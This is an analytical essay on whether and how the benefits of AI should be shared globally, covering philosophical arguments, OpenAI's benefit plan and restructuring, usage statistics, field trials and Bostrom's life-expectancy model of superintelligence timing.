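Suppose everyone has enough to live on, but a small elite uses AI to live far longer than anyone else and keeps the treatment to itself. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh explain what is wrong in cases like this by appealing to beneficence, the duty to do good for others. Its most demanding form is act consequentialism, which requires each of us always to do whatever leads to the best overall result. Developers who hoard a technology that could help billions violate this requirement. But many philosophers reject the theory because it asks too much of people and permits sacrificing some for the sake of others.

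The paper therefore relies on a weaker principle: if we can achieve something extraordinarily good while sacrificing little ourselves, we ought to do it. Almost everyone accepts something like this. It covers any kind of benefit and doesn't require the recipients to be poor.

The Chamberlens could have published the design of the forceps and lost little except their advantage, but an advanced AI system is expensive to build and uses computing power every time somebody runs it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that we should judge the cost relative to the gain. Suppose a company could spend $10 billion to give a billion people something worth $100 each. The gain is $100 billion, ten times the cost, so the cost is minor by that measure, even if it bankrupts the company.

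The weaker principle is attractive largely because it demands only small sacrifices. If, as this reply suggests, it can demand any sacrifice that is small compared with the good it does, then it becomes nearly as demanding as the consequentialism that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh wanted to avoid. The philosopher Richard Miller holds that the absolute size of the giver's sacrifice always matters, and on that view the company could refuse. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that morality sometimes requires substantial sacrifices, which is true but doesn't settle whether it requires this one.

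A better reply is that good institutions can reduce the sacrifice. A company could charge full prices in rich countries and use part of the revenue to subsidise poor ones, or a government could pay for the service. Inventors would then recover their costs while other people still benefited.

Beneficence is also a weak basis for a claim that everyone holds. It favours helping many people a great deal, but the last few may be very expensive to reach. If connecting one mountain village costs as much as connecting a city of a million, someone who wants to do the most good will choose the city, so the villagers' claim would need a different basis.

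### Circumstances of birth

A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times more likely to die before the age of five than one born in a high-income country. Where average output per person is below $1,000 a year, almost nobody can reach what would be an average income in a rich country, however hard they work. Luck egalitarians think such differences are unjust because people should not be worse off than others through no fault of their own. They conclude that people with good luck have a responsibility to help those without it. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add that access to major technologies has long shaped which countries prosper, so sharing AI is one of the more powerful ways to help.

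The argument depends only on the fact that children don't choose their birthplace, so a reader can accept it whether they blame colonialism, bad government or geography for some countries' poverty. It also applies beyond basic needs, because one child can have far better prospects than another even when both have enough to eat.

One objection is that rich people could address unequal prospects simply by sending money. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology affects opportunities for a long time after it arrives, and that rich countries aren't sending enough money anyway. The objection is also much weaker because redistributed profits count as material benefit, so a company could satisfy the Central Claim by paying out money instead of giving access to its AI.

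Other critics agree that the lottery of birth is unfair but deny that they owe anything for a situation they didn't create. The paper has less of an answer to them. It points out that most people take fairness seriously in ordinary life, then suggests that fairness need not be the only source of duties, since the world economy may be another.

Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't quite support a claim held by everyone. The heir to an AI fortune in California, for example, has been very lucky, so the argument implies that the heir has a duty to others but no claim against them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe the argument as global in scope, and it does apply to every country, but it supports claims only for people who are worse off than somebody else.

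### The shared stock of knowledge

Computers run on logic that mathematicians such as Leibniz and Boole worked out centuries ago. AI companies also depend on schools, universities, power grids and the text that millions of people have put online. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh describe all of this as a "global tree of knowledge" that no company or country could have grown alone. Stephen Downes, who blogs about education, has likewise argued that AI's benefits belong to everyone because a whole culture produced AI, starting by paying to teach people to read.

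The argument has a historical part and a contemporary one. Historically, scientists have taken from a common store of ideas on the understanding that they would add to it, a norm that the sociologist Robert Merton called communalism. Scientists usually comply by publishing their research. When publication would be dangerous because a technology can do great harm as well as good, a developer could provide safe services instead. The contemporary part concerns people who contribute now, including rare-earth miners, teachers, transport workers and taxpayers. Everyone who contributes to a joint effort should get something back, and wages alone may not be a fair return.

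Robert Nozick objected to this kind of reasoning in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street. You have enjoyed listening from your window, and now it is your turn to give up a day to run the programme. Nozick thought you don't have to, because you never asked for the entertainment, and people can't put you in their debt by giving you benefits you didn't request.

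Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the person at the window, go out and collect public knowledge on an industrial scale, train systems on it and sell the results. This convincingly answers the complaint about unrequested gifts. A developer might still object that nobody chooses to be born into a world full of accumulated science. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh respond that this may be a reason not to force anyone to pay, but that someone who gains so much from a shared practice still ought in fairness to contribute.

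That reply is limited because Nozick's main concern was whether others may compel repayment, and the paper mostly defends a duty of fairness, which might not be enforceable. An unenforceable duty could persuade a willing company to share, but it wouldn't by itself justify taxing one that refused.

It is harder to show that everyone contributed. The Sentinelese, who live on an island in the Bay of Bengal and refuse contact with outsiders, have almost certainly added nothing to the data or supply chains behind AI. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise the case of remote islanders and make two replies. The more practical one is that nobody can measure billions of tiny contributions, so the best policy is to assume that everyone made one. That makes sense for a farmer whose taxes paid for a road to a copper mine, but less so for the Sentinelese, because there is much less doubt about whether they contributed.

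The other reply is that AI uses natural resources that belong to all of humanity. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that the earth in its uncultivated state is common property, and some modern philosophers propose that resource users pay into a global trust. Catholic social teaching similarly holds that the goods of the earth are meant for everyone, though it also accepts private property. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite *Magnifica Humanitas*, the first encyclical, or formal papal letter, by Pope Leo XIV. In the letter, published in May 2026, Leo urged AI developers to work for the common good rather than profit, according to the Associated Press' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026).

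Common ownership of natural resources would give the Sentinelese a claim whether or not they contributed to AI. But the claim would be to a return on the metals, land and energy that AI uses, which may account for only part of what AI is worth. The same argument would apply to a bicycle factory, so it is a reason to share the proceeds of natural resources generally, and AI is a special case only because it uses a lot of them.

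Some researchers think that measuring contributions is less hopeless than Gabriel and Kasirzadeh suggest. In *AI distribution and Shapley value*, Mulligan (2026) announced a paper that separates what AI developers add, such as fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), from what other people supply, such as algorithms and training data. The method uses the Shapley value, a concept from game theory. A party's Shapley value is the average amount it adds when it joins a project, taken over every possible order in which the parties could join.

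In an invented example, an AI system worth 100 needs both a company and the public's knowledge. Whichever is added second contributes the full 100 and the other contributes nothing, so each contributes 50 on average across the two possible orders. The table shows how the result changes when we describe the parties differently.

| Parties | Companies' share | Public's share |
|---|---|---|
| One company and the public, both essential | 50 | 50 |
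| One company and two halves of the public, all essential | 33 | 67 |
| Two rival companies, either of which would do, and the public | 17 each | 67 |

The public does better when the company has a rival, which seems right, because a company that others could replace has added less. But the public also gains 17 when we count it as two groups instead of one, even though nothing about the project has changed. So the method gives exact numbers only after we decide who the parties are. In every version, a group that adds nothing gets nothing. A precise measure of contribution would therefore weaken the case for paying everyone, which rests partly on our ignorance of who contributed what.

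### Global economic institutions

Citizens can demand that their state justify its economic rules, because the rules organise their cooperation, the state enforces them, and nobody can easily opt out. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the world economy now has the same features. Countries depend on one another's trade, and they use treaties and sanctions to punish those who break the rules. These arrangements shape the lives of people who never agreed to them. If so, principles of justice also apply to the world economy, and it falls far short of them. About 650 million people are hungry and 150 million children are stunted. Some of the rules contribute to this, such as trade agreements that protect industries in rich countries and the practice of letting whoever rules a country sell its natural resources.

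Not everyone accepts that duties of equality between citizens extend to the whole world. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote the philosopher Thomas Nagel in support of a minimal duty to help people who are starving, but in the same 2005 article Nagel rejected a wider duty of global equality. Nagel thought that such duties arise only between people who live under one sovereign state, because the state coerces them in their own name. On his view, the World Trade Organization doesn't create these duties because it doesn't claim to act in anyone's name in that way.

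The paper's reply is that the world economy falls short even of weaker principles, which require only that everyone reach a decent minimum. The evidence on hunger supports this. But like the claim based on human rights, a claim to a decent minimum ends once people have that minimum. The argument supports a more open-ended claim only if we side with philosophers such as Simon Caney and Charles Beitz, who apply the same egalitarian standards between countries as within them.

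It's also unclear why the remedy for a bad trade rule should be a share of AI rather than a better rule. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh want better rules too. They put the main responsibility on rich countries and on those who profit most from global supply chains, but extend responsibility to technologists because reform isn't happening and technology is a powerful means of helping. I put more weight on a warning they quote from the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz that AI could reverse the gains poorer countries have made by joining the world economy.

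An AI company whose product had that effect would be one of the causes of the injustice, not just a bystander with the means to help.

### Larger shares but not exclusive ones

The Central Claim rules out a right to exclusive benefit, the kind the Chamberlens acted on. It doesn't require equal shares. Article 27 also protects the "moral and material interests" of people who create scientific work, and a company that invests more effort or contributes more may deserve a larger return. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh add a practical reason to pay inventors well, since future technologies depend on continued investment.

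The paper argues that an exclusive right is hard to justify even on libertarian grounds. Owning something gives everyone else a duty to leave it alone, and it is unclear how one person's work can impose a duty on billions of others, especially if those others helped or have claims of their own. Nozick had an answer, which the paper doesn't discuss, that a researcher who invents a drug and sells it only on their own terms leaves other people no worse off than if the drug had never existed, so nobody has grounds to complain.

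Palfijn's forceps show the limits of that answer. If someone else would soon have made the same discovery, we should compare the outcome with a world in which the invention arrives a little later. Nozick accepted this and suggested that patents should last roughly as long as an independent discovery would have taken. Several companies now build AI systems of similar ability, so even by Nozick's standard, an exclusive right to most advances in AI would be short.

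How much each person can claim remains vague. It depends on how badly off people are, how large the gains are, who contributed and whether governments are doing their part. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh conclude only that in a world like ours everyone should get "something significant". They call their case *pro tanto*, meaning it gives a real reason to share that other considerations could outweigh.

The paper specifies neither an amount nor a benchmark, and the missing benchmark matters more. In the Boom, each office worker's income falls from $30,000 to $24,000. Suppose each also gets a free AI assistant worth $1,000 a year. They seem to have benefited by the paper's definition of material benefit, because they have received a service that they use, yet they are $5,000 poorer than today. A stricter reading would require a net gain, and whether they have one depends on the benchmark.

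Together, the five arguments cover more people than any one of them does alone. The heir in California has no claim based on need or bad luck, but may have paid taxes that supported research. The Sentinelese contributed nothing, but they may have a claim based on common ownership, or on need if disease threatened them. Nearly everyone has a claim under at least one of the arguments. But the claims differ in strength and are often against different parties, so it doesn't follow that any one company owes something to every person on Earth.

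The paper seems to have drawn no published reply so far, and the main objections to it are still those that Gabriel and Kasirzadeh raise themselves. They deliberately leave their practical advice open, and would accept free or subsidised technology, redistributed profits, new international partnerships or ordinary sales, provided that prices don't keep people out. They note that markets have already spread consumer AI quickly, but doubt that markets alone will reach everyone, because many places lack the infrastructure to run it and few companies design products for the people who live there.

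## Access to AI as the benefit promised

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, proposes to benefit everyone by giving them access to AI. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, sets the company three goals, one of which is to "give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". The company defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

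People can spend money from a windfall fund on whatever they need most, but the value of access to AI depends on what they can do with it. A promise of access therefore needs more evidence that people will benefit than a promise of cash does.

### From the Charter to the plan

Researchers had endorsed broad benefit before OpenAI made it a formal commitment. The Asilomar principles came out of a 2017 Future of Life Institute conference in California. Under one of them, the Shared Benefit Principle, AI technologies should "benefit and empower as many people as possible". The principle doesn't specify who must act on it, and it would be hard to prove that anyone had broken it.

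OpenAI's 2018 Charter went further. Under the heading "Broadly distributed benefits", the company commits to using any influence it gains over AGI for the benefit of all, and to avoiding uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It also accepts a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity, meaning a duty to put humanity's interests first, as a trustee does for a beneficiary.

OpenAI's Charter doesn't promise anyone a product. OpenAI would even count its mission as fulfilled if it helped someone else build safe and beneficial AGI. If a safety-conscious rival came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and assist it, typically once the rival had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within two years.

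By April 2026 the emphasis had moved to people's use of AI. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) wanted to put "truly general AI" in the hands of as many people as possible, and expected this to help give everyone an excellent life. He also said that governments may need new economic models if everyone is to share in the gains, and that AI companies shouldn't make the key decisions alone. Under the last of the five principles, OpenAI may revise the others. For example, it might give users less freedom in order to protect better against new risks.

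OpenAI's plan followed in June. NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Has A Plan To Ensure AI Benefits Everyone* reported its title as "Built to benefit everyone: our plan". OpenAI's page now has the title "Built for broad benefit", though the plan's goals still refer to everyone.

### What the plan promises

Altman and Pachocki give everyday examples of benefit, such as making sense of a medical bill, starting a small business or caring for an ageing parent. In each case, the person chooses the goal and AI helps to achieve it. This comes closest to a desire theory of well-being, and has the advantage that OpenAI doesn't have to decide what is good for people. It also shares that theory's weakness, which is that people can want things that do them no good.

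The intended recipients are all people on Earth, along with companies, communities and countries. Babies, people with severe dementia and some others can't use an AI system, so they would benefit only through whoever looks after them.

The commitments are much looser than the goals. Altman and Pachocki write that AI should be available to everyone "as much as they need", but they give no price, date or minimum amount of use. For their second goal, faster economic growth, they write that everyone should have "an opportunity for a meaningful share" of the prosperity. An opportunity falls short of material benefit as Gabriel and Kasirzadeh define it. The plan's only date is for the remaining goal, an automated AI researcher. OpenAI believes that AI may be doing a significant fraction of its research by March 2028.

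It is therefore hard to say what would count as failure. The plan's clearest test is the future that Altman and Pachocki rule out, in which a few institutions control most of the capability and most of the gains. That could happen even if everyone had a personal AGI. Suppose each farmer can run one copy of a system for an hour a day while an investment firm runs a million copies around the clock. The firm would then have nearly all the power. A usable version of the promise would have to specify how much computing each person gets, how far the free system may lag behind the best one, and what access may cost relative to local incomes.

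Some people can't get the product even if they can pay for it. In January 2025, GovAI found that OpenAI didn't offer ChatGPT in Belarus, China, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria or Venezuela, which together have about a fifth of the world's population. Many people in China have good Chinese systems instead. But OpenAI can't overrule governments that block its service or forbid it to sell there, so a company can't promise to reach everyone by itself.

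Altman and Pachocki compare AI to the arrival of electricity in a rural American town in the 1920s. The comparison helps explain why access matters, but it also counts against relying on companies to provide that access. In the mid-1930s only about a tenth of American farms had electricity, because private utilities saw little profit in running lines to them. Most of the rest got it after the federal government began lending to rural cooperatives.

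### Who is owed what after the restructuring

OpenAI was once more definite about who would get its profits. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit but then needed billions of dollars for computing power, so in March 2019 it announced a new company in which investors and employees could earn only a limited return (OpenAI, 2019). The first investors could receive up to 100 times what they put in, and anything above that cap went to the nonprofit. This resembled a Windfall Clause with a top rate of 100%.

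In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held 26% of the restructured company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to additional shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

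Whether the public gained from the exchange depends on how much money the company eventually makes. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the full details of the old caps, so suppose they allowed investors and employees $1 trillion in total. The table leaves out the warrant and the nonprofit's previous small direct stake.

| Total returns to all owners | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26% |
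|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

The two arrangements are worth the same to the nonprofit if OpenAI is worth about $1.35 trillion. The new one is better for the nonprofit below that value, and the old one is much better far above it. So the restructuring protects the public if OpenAI is only moderately successful, but gives up most of the gains if AI transforms the economy, which is the case the caps were designed for. The warrant could recover some of the difference, but at $10 trillion it would have to raise the Foundation's stake from 26% to 90% to recover all of it.

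Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by campaigners including a former OpenAI employee, reaches a similar conclusion. It says the stake and the warrant together are unlikely to match the expected value of what the nonprofit gave up, and that the change is otherwise a loss for the public. The campaigners also worry that the warrant rewards speed, since it pays only if the company grows tenfold by a deadline.

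The Foundation kept its power to appoint the company's directors. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that a special "Class N" share would let the Foundation keep control of the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake. But nearly all of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, so they were supervising themselves. Other shareholders can also remove some directors by a two-thirds vote.

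The attorneys general of California and Delaware made the company accept 20 conditions before they agreed not to object. One requires directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in decisions about safety or security. Another commits the company to the principles of the Charter. The first rule is strong, but it doesn't cover most decisions about access. When directors set a price for Kenya or decide how much to offer for free, they may weigh the mission against profit.

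Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The girl in Azerbaijan therefore has a legal representative in dealings with OpenAI, which she lacks with most companies. However, Delaware's voters elect the attorney general, and the girl cannot vote there.

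The Foundation's grants could reach her more directly. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) announced an initial $25 billion commitment to health research and to technical defences against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. The Foundation reported holdings of $167 billion at the end of 2025 in a tax filing, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). That is about $20 for every person alive. It granted about $41 million that year, or half a cent per person, but it had started the year with only $14 million and received its shares in late October. American law generally requires private foundations to give away at least 5% of their holdings a year. The Foundation is a public charity, so the rule doesn't apply to it, but giving at that rate would come to about a dollar per person each year.

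### Benefits that markets would supply anyway

OpenAI has commercial reasons to sell most of what the plan describes. A stricter account of benefit would count only the good that markets wouldn't supply by default. Markets leave some good undone for two main reasons. A company can't charge everyone who gains from, say, an AI system that helps slow climate change. Companies also invest according to what customers will pay, so a small convenience for a rich customer can be a better investment than something that would change a poor customer's life.

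On the stricter account, an ordinary ChatGPT subscription in California doesn't count as broad benefit, but free medical data for researchers or a service for people who will never be profitable customers might. A for-profit company can supply such things as well as a charity can.

One objection to counting only the benefits an ordinary company would not have provided is that markets may supply most of the good that AI ever does. Cheap crop advice is worth the same to a farmer whether the seller wanted to help or to make money, and an account that ignores it could miss the farmer's largest benefit from AI. This is a good reason to count every benefit when asking whether AI has made people better off. The stricter account is more useful for judging a pledge. OpenAI presents its mission as distinguishing it from an ordinary company, so its pledge should be compared with what an ordinary company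 would have done.

That comparison is difficult in practice because a company that charges less than it could in order to win customers looks the same as a generous one until it raises its prices. GovAI suggests that AI companies may already be keeping prices low for this reason.

### What countries could share

OpenAI's plan focuses on one way of spreading the benefits of AI. The 2025 GovAI report by Dennis, Manning and colleagues distinguishes three ways for companies and countries to share these benefits across borders.

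| What is shared | Examples | Who gains first | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources for building AI | Pooled computing power, training for engineers, open datasets | Local developers | Each resource is of little use without the others |
| Access to finished systems | Subsidies, lower prices, freely downloadable models | People with a device and a connection | Many people have neither |
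| Financial proceeds | Cash payments, shares in AI companies, a global fund | Anyone who receives the money, including the poorest | Companies and voters have to give it up |

The best choice depends on the motive. People who mainly want to reduce poverty have good reason to prefer money, because recipients can spend it on AI or on something they need more. A government that wants to make its own decisions about technology will care more about resources, since neither cash nor a chatbot subscription gives it engineers and data centres. Keeping the engineers is also a problem. In 2022, only about a fifth of AI researchers who had trained in India still worked there.

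The third motive is geopolitical. A leading country might offer AI to others in return for accepting safety rules, much as the United States shared civilian nuclear technology under its "Atoms for Peace" programme. It might also share defensive tools because an attack or an epidemic abroad could spread, or share AI to gain allies and customers. Sharing could also make an AI race less intense, because a country that expects part of the winner's gains has less to lose by staying out. But if the leader shares the technology itself, a country that was too far behind to compete may catch up enough to join the race.

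Access is the easiest form of benefit for companies to support because it brings them users, but price still limits it. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, or $240 a year, which was at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. GovAI also estimated that moderate use by a software developer would cost $18 a month, equal to 9% of average monthly output per person in India and 17% in Ethiopia. At the time, no leading AI company adjusted its subscription price to local incomes. In August 2025, OpenAI launched a cheaper plan, ChatGPT Go, in India at 399 rupees a month, less than $5.

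Internet access is also very uneven within poor regions. One study that GovAI cites found that 47% of people in cities in sub-Saharan Africa had Internet access, compared with 12% of people in the countryside. Women in the region were 37% less likely than men to use mobile Internet. Building a mobile phone mast would be the most useful first step toward access to AI for many villages.

GovAI takes seriously the possibility that sharing schemes are unnecessary, because software spreads quickly and its price has been falling. It also doubts that rich countries would keep large promises. The United Nations asks them to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 wealthy donors did in 2023.

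### Dependence on the supplier

Suppose a health ministry adopts a foreign AI system to read X-rays. The system works well, so the country stops training radiologists. Ten years later, the supplier's government threatens to withdraw the system unless the country changes its vote on a trade agreement. Patients have benefited every year, but the ministry is now in a weaker position than if it had never adopted the system.

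In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that sharing is likely to reinforce the power of the United States and China, which already lead in AI. They point to global health, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for research but have usually failed to get a fair share of the resulting products. They also doubt that promoting sharing as a tool of American influence will lead to a scheme that gives poorer countries more independence.

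GovAI accepts much of this and describes a more cynical version. A leading country could restrict exports of a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in exchange for concessions. It could call this benefit sharing, although the other country would have been better off with no restriction and no deal. The deal counts as a benefit only if we compare it with the restriction rather than with ordinary trade.

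Dependence on a supplier is sometimes worth accepting. Most countries already import medicines, aircraft and phones that they couldn't make, and few would be better off without them. The danger is greatest when there is only one supplier, when it can cut off the service instantly, and when local skills have disappeared. Freely downloadable models prevent an instant cutoff, because nobody can take back a copy that is already running on a local computer. This is also a serious drawback, because criminals can keep their copies too.

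Wiaterek and Snoeij think that some countries have more bargaining power than they use. Their example is India, which was OpenAI's second-largest market in 2025 and could ask for local computing capacity and expertise as well as access. A small country doesn't have this leverage alone, but a regional alliance might have it.

### Who uses AI now

Microsoft publishes the broadest figures on use, which estimate the share of working-age people who used a generative AI product during a given period. It bases these estimates on activity on its own products, adjusted for differences in devices and Internet access. Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. It uses "Global North" and "Global South" to mean, roughly, richer and poorer countries.

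| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| Global South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% |
| World | 15.1% | 16.3% | 17.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| North's rate divided by South's | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 |

The figures for 2025 come from Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2025 H2* (2026), and the regional figures for 2026 come from Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026). Microsoft describes a widening divide between the North and the South, and the gap in their rates of use has grown in percentage points. The ratio between the two rates has hardly changed, because use has grown at a similar proportional rate in both. If the South keeps adding users at its recent pace, it will reach the North's present rate in two to six years. That supports the view that AI spreads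 without much help, but the North's rate will also have risen by then.

The countries where leading AI companies are based do not necessarily have the highest rates of AI use. In early 2026, 70.1% of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates used generative AI, the highest share in the world, while the United States ranked 21st with 31.3%, according to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). South Africa ranked 46th of 147 economies with 23.1%, IT-Online reported.

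AI use depends heavily on a country's income. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Microsoft's measure of AI use, found a strong correlation between use and national output. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* found that use drops most sharply in countries where output per person is below $20,000 a year, and estimates that nearly four billion people lack the electricity, connection or computing that AI requires. Language is a separate barrier. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, have lower use than their income and Internet access would predict. The language barrier may be easier to remove, because use rose quickly in parts of Asia as AI systems improved in Asian languages.

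Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that the estimates are less certain for Russia, Iran and parts of China, where coverage is limited. A more basic limit is that someone who asked one question in three months counts the same as someone who uses AI all day. The figures measure how far access has spread, not whether users are better off.

### Whether access helps

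Randomised trials are better evidence because they compare people who were given AI with similar people who weren't. Three early trials used GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, and all took place outside the richest countries.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues, reports an experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Some owners got an AI mentor on WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide. Over five months, the mentor had no detectable effect on average revenue and profit, but owners who had been doing well improved by roughly 15%, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse. Both kinds of owner asked the mentor for advice, but the struggling owners tended to ask about harder problems.

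A trial in Nigeria had better results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (2025), De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues studied secondary school students who practised English with an AI tutor for six weeks in after-school sessions guided by teachers. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations compared with students who weren't in the programme, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 59th percentile. Students at every level gained, but girls and those who had started ahead gained most.

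The design of the tool also matters. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) followed nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey as they practised mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more of the practice problems correctly than students without one, but scored 17% lower on a later exam taken without AI. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of answers did far better in practice than those without AI, and about as well on the exam.

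Current models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the average effects may be larger now, but that doesn't mean the differences between people have disappeared. In Kenya and Nigeria the people who started ahead gained most, whereas in Noy and Zhang's writing experiment the people who started behind gained most. Writing a short document is a well-defined task in which AI can supply most of the skill. A kiosk owner has to tell good advice from bad, and a mistake does the most harm to an owner who is already struggling. If the goal is to help the people who are worst off, a teacher or adviser who helps them use the system may be as valuable as the system itself.

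A trial also can't show what happens when everyone has access. If an AI mentor helps one kiosk owner win customers from the kiosk next door, the trial records the first owner's gain but may miss the second owner's loss. If both owners had the same mentor, much of that gain could vanish, though their customers might get better service. The same problem applies to wages, since a person who receives a personal AGI could still lose a job to someone else's. Learning English is different, because one student's progress doesn't undo another's.

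## Benefit counted in years of life for people now alive

None of these trials measured whether AI helped anyone live longer, though longer life could be its greatest benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from ageing and disease. In a working paper from February 2026, Bostrom asks when superintelligence should arrive if all that matters is how long and how well people now alive will live.

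Bostrom compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease. The operation could kill the patient today, but without it the disease will probably do so within months. He thinks this comparison is better than Russian roulette, which several writers have used. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. That is true of each person now alive but not of humanity, so his answer works only if future generations don't count.

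### The simplest model

Health economists often measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs). A year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0, so ten years in a condition rated 0.5 equal five QALYs. A health service can then compare a drug that extends life with one that only relieves pain.

The paper's first model counts years of life and ignores their quality. People now alive have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age of the world's population (a little over 30). The model assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and lower everyone's yearly risk of death to about 0.07%, the risk for a healthy person in their early twenties in a rich country. If the risk stayed at that level, people would live about another 1,400 years on average (1/0.0007).

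Suppose the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately. Launching then raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. At a risk of 90%, for example, life expectancy would be 140 years, more than three times what it is now.

To account for quality of life, Bostrom assumes that a year lived after the launch is worth two or ten present years. The table shows the highest risk at which launching would still increase QALYs.

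| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Years as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The exact figure of 1,400 years hardly matters, since even 400 years would give a limit of 90%. Whether superintelligence would cure ageing at all matters much more. If it added only 20 years of ordinary quality, the limit would be a third.

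### Waiting for a safer launch

The first model allows only two choices, to launch now or never. But a delay could give researchers time to make superintelligence safer, while people went on dying of other causes. Let p₀ be the risk of launching today, r the rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m₀ and m₁ the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). The wait that gives the longest life expectancy is

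t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the result is negative. A risk that falls by 10% a year corresponds to an r of about 0.105.

Roughly, waiting another year is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by more than the chance of dying that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year removes about two percentage points of risk. But the average person has a 2.5% chance of dying in that year, and the launch would have succeeded four times out of five, so waiting also brings about a 2% chance of dying and missing a successful launch. The two effects nearly cancel, and the best wait is only eight months.

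At a starting risk of 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years if the risk falls by 10% a year and 3.9 years if it falls by 50% a year, because fast progress soon finishes the job. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, the model favours launching immediately, since waiting achieves so little. (The paper's table gives 14.3 years for a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, but its formula gives 31.4.)

If the risk falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch under the model is when it reaches about 19%, whether it started at 50% or 95%. Even when that means waiting a decade or more, the system launched still has nearly a one-in-five chance of killing everyone.

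### Discounting and diminishing value

People may care less about a year of life in the distant future than about next year. The paper's medium setting discounts the future by 3% a year, so a year of life 23 years from now counts about half as much as one today. At that rate, the 1,400 years of life a successful launch offers count as about 33, and the 40 years people already have count as about 18. A successful launch then offers less than twice what people already have, instead of 35 times as much, and the highest risk worth taking drops from 97% to 44%.

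Most people would also refuse a coin flip that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom allows for this by making each extra year worth less than the one before. In the medium version, the value of a life is proportional to its QALYs raised to the power 0.74, a typical figure from health economics. This correction is mild, because someone with these preferences would still accept a 40% chance of dying today to double their remaining years, and it seems unlikely that many people would. Nobody has ever had to choose between 40 years and 1,400, so the right exponent for that choice is a guess.

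Each row of the next table adds one refinement to the row above. The waits come from Bostrom's paper, and the limits in the second column follow from its formulas.

| What the model includes | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching | Best wait: 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 1% a year | Best wait: 50% risk, falling 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
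| Years of life only | 97% | 8 months | None | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount | 44% | 2.6 years | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | None | 6.7 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 61% | 1.1 years | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

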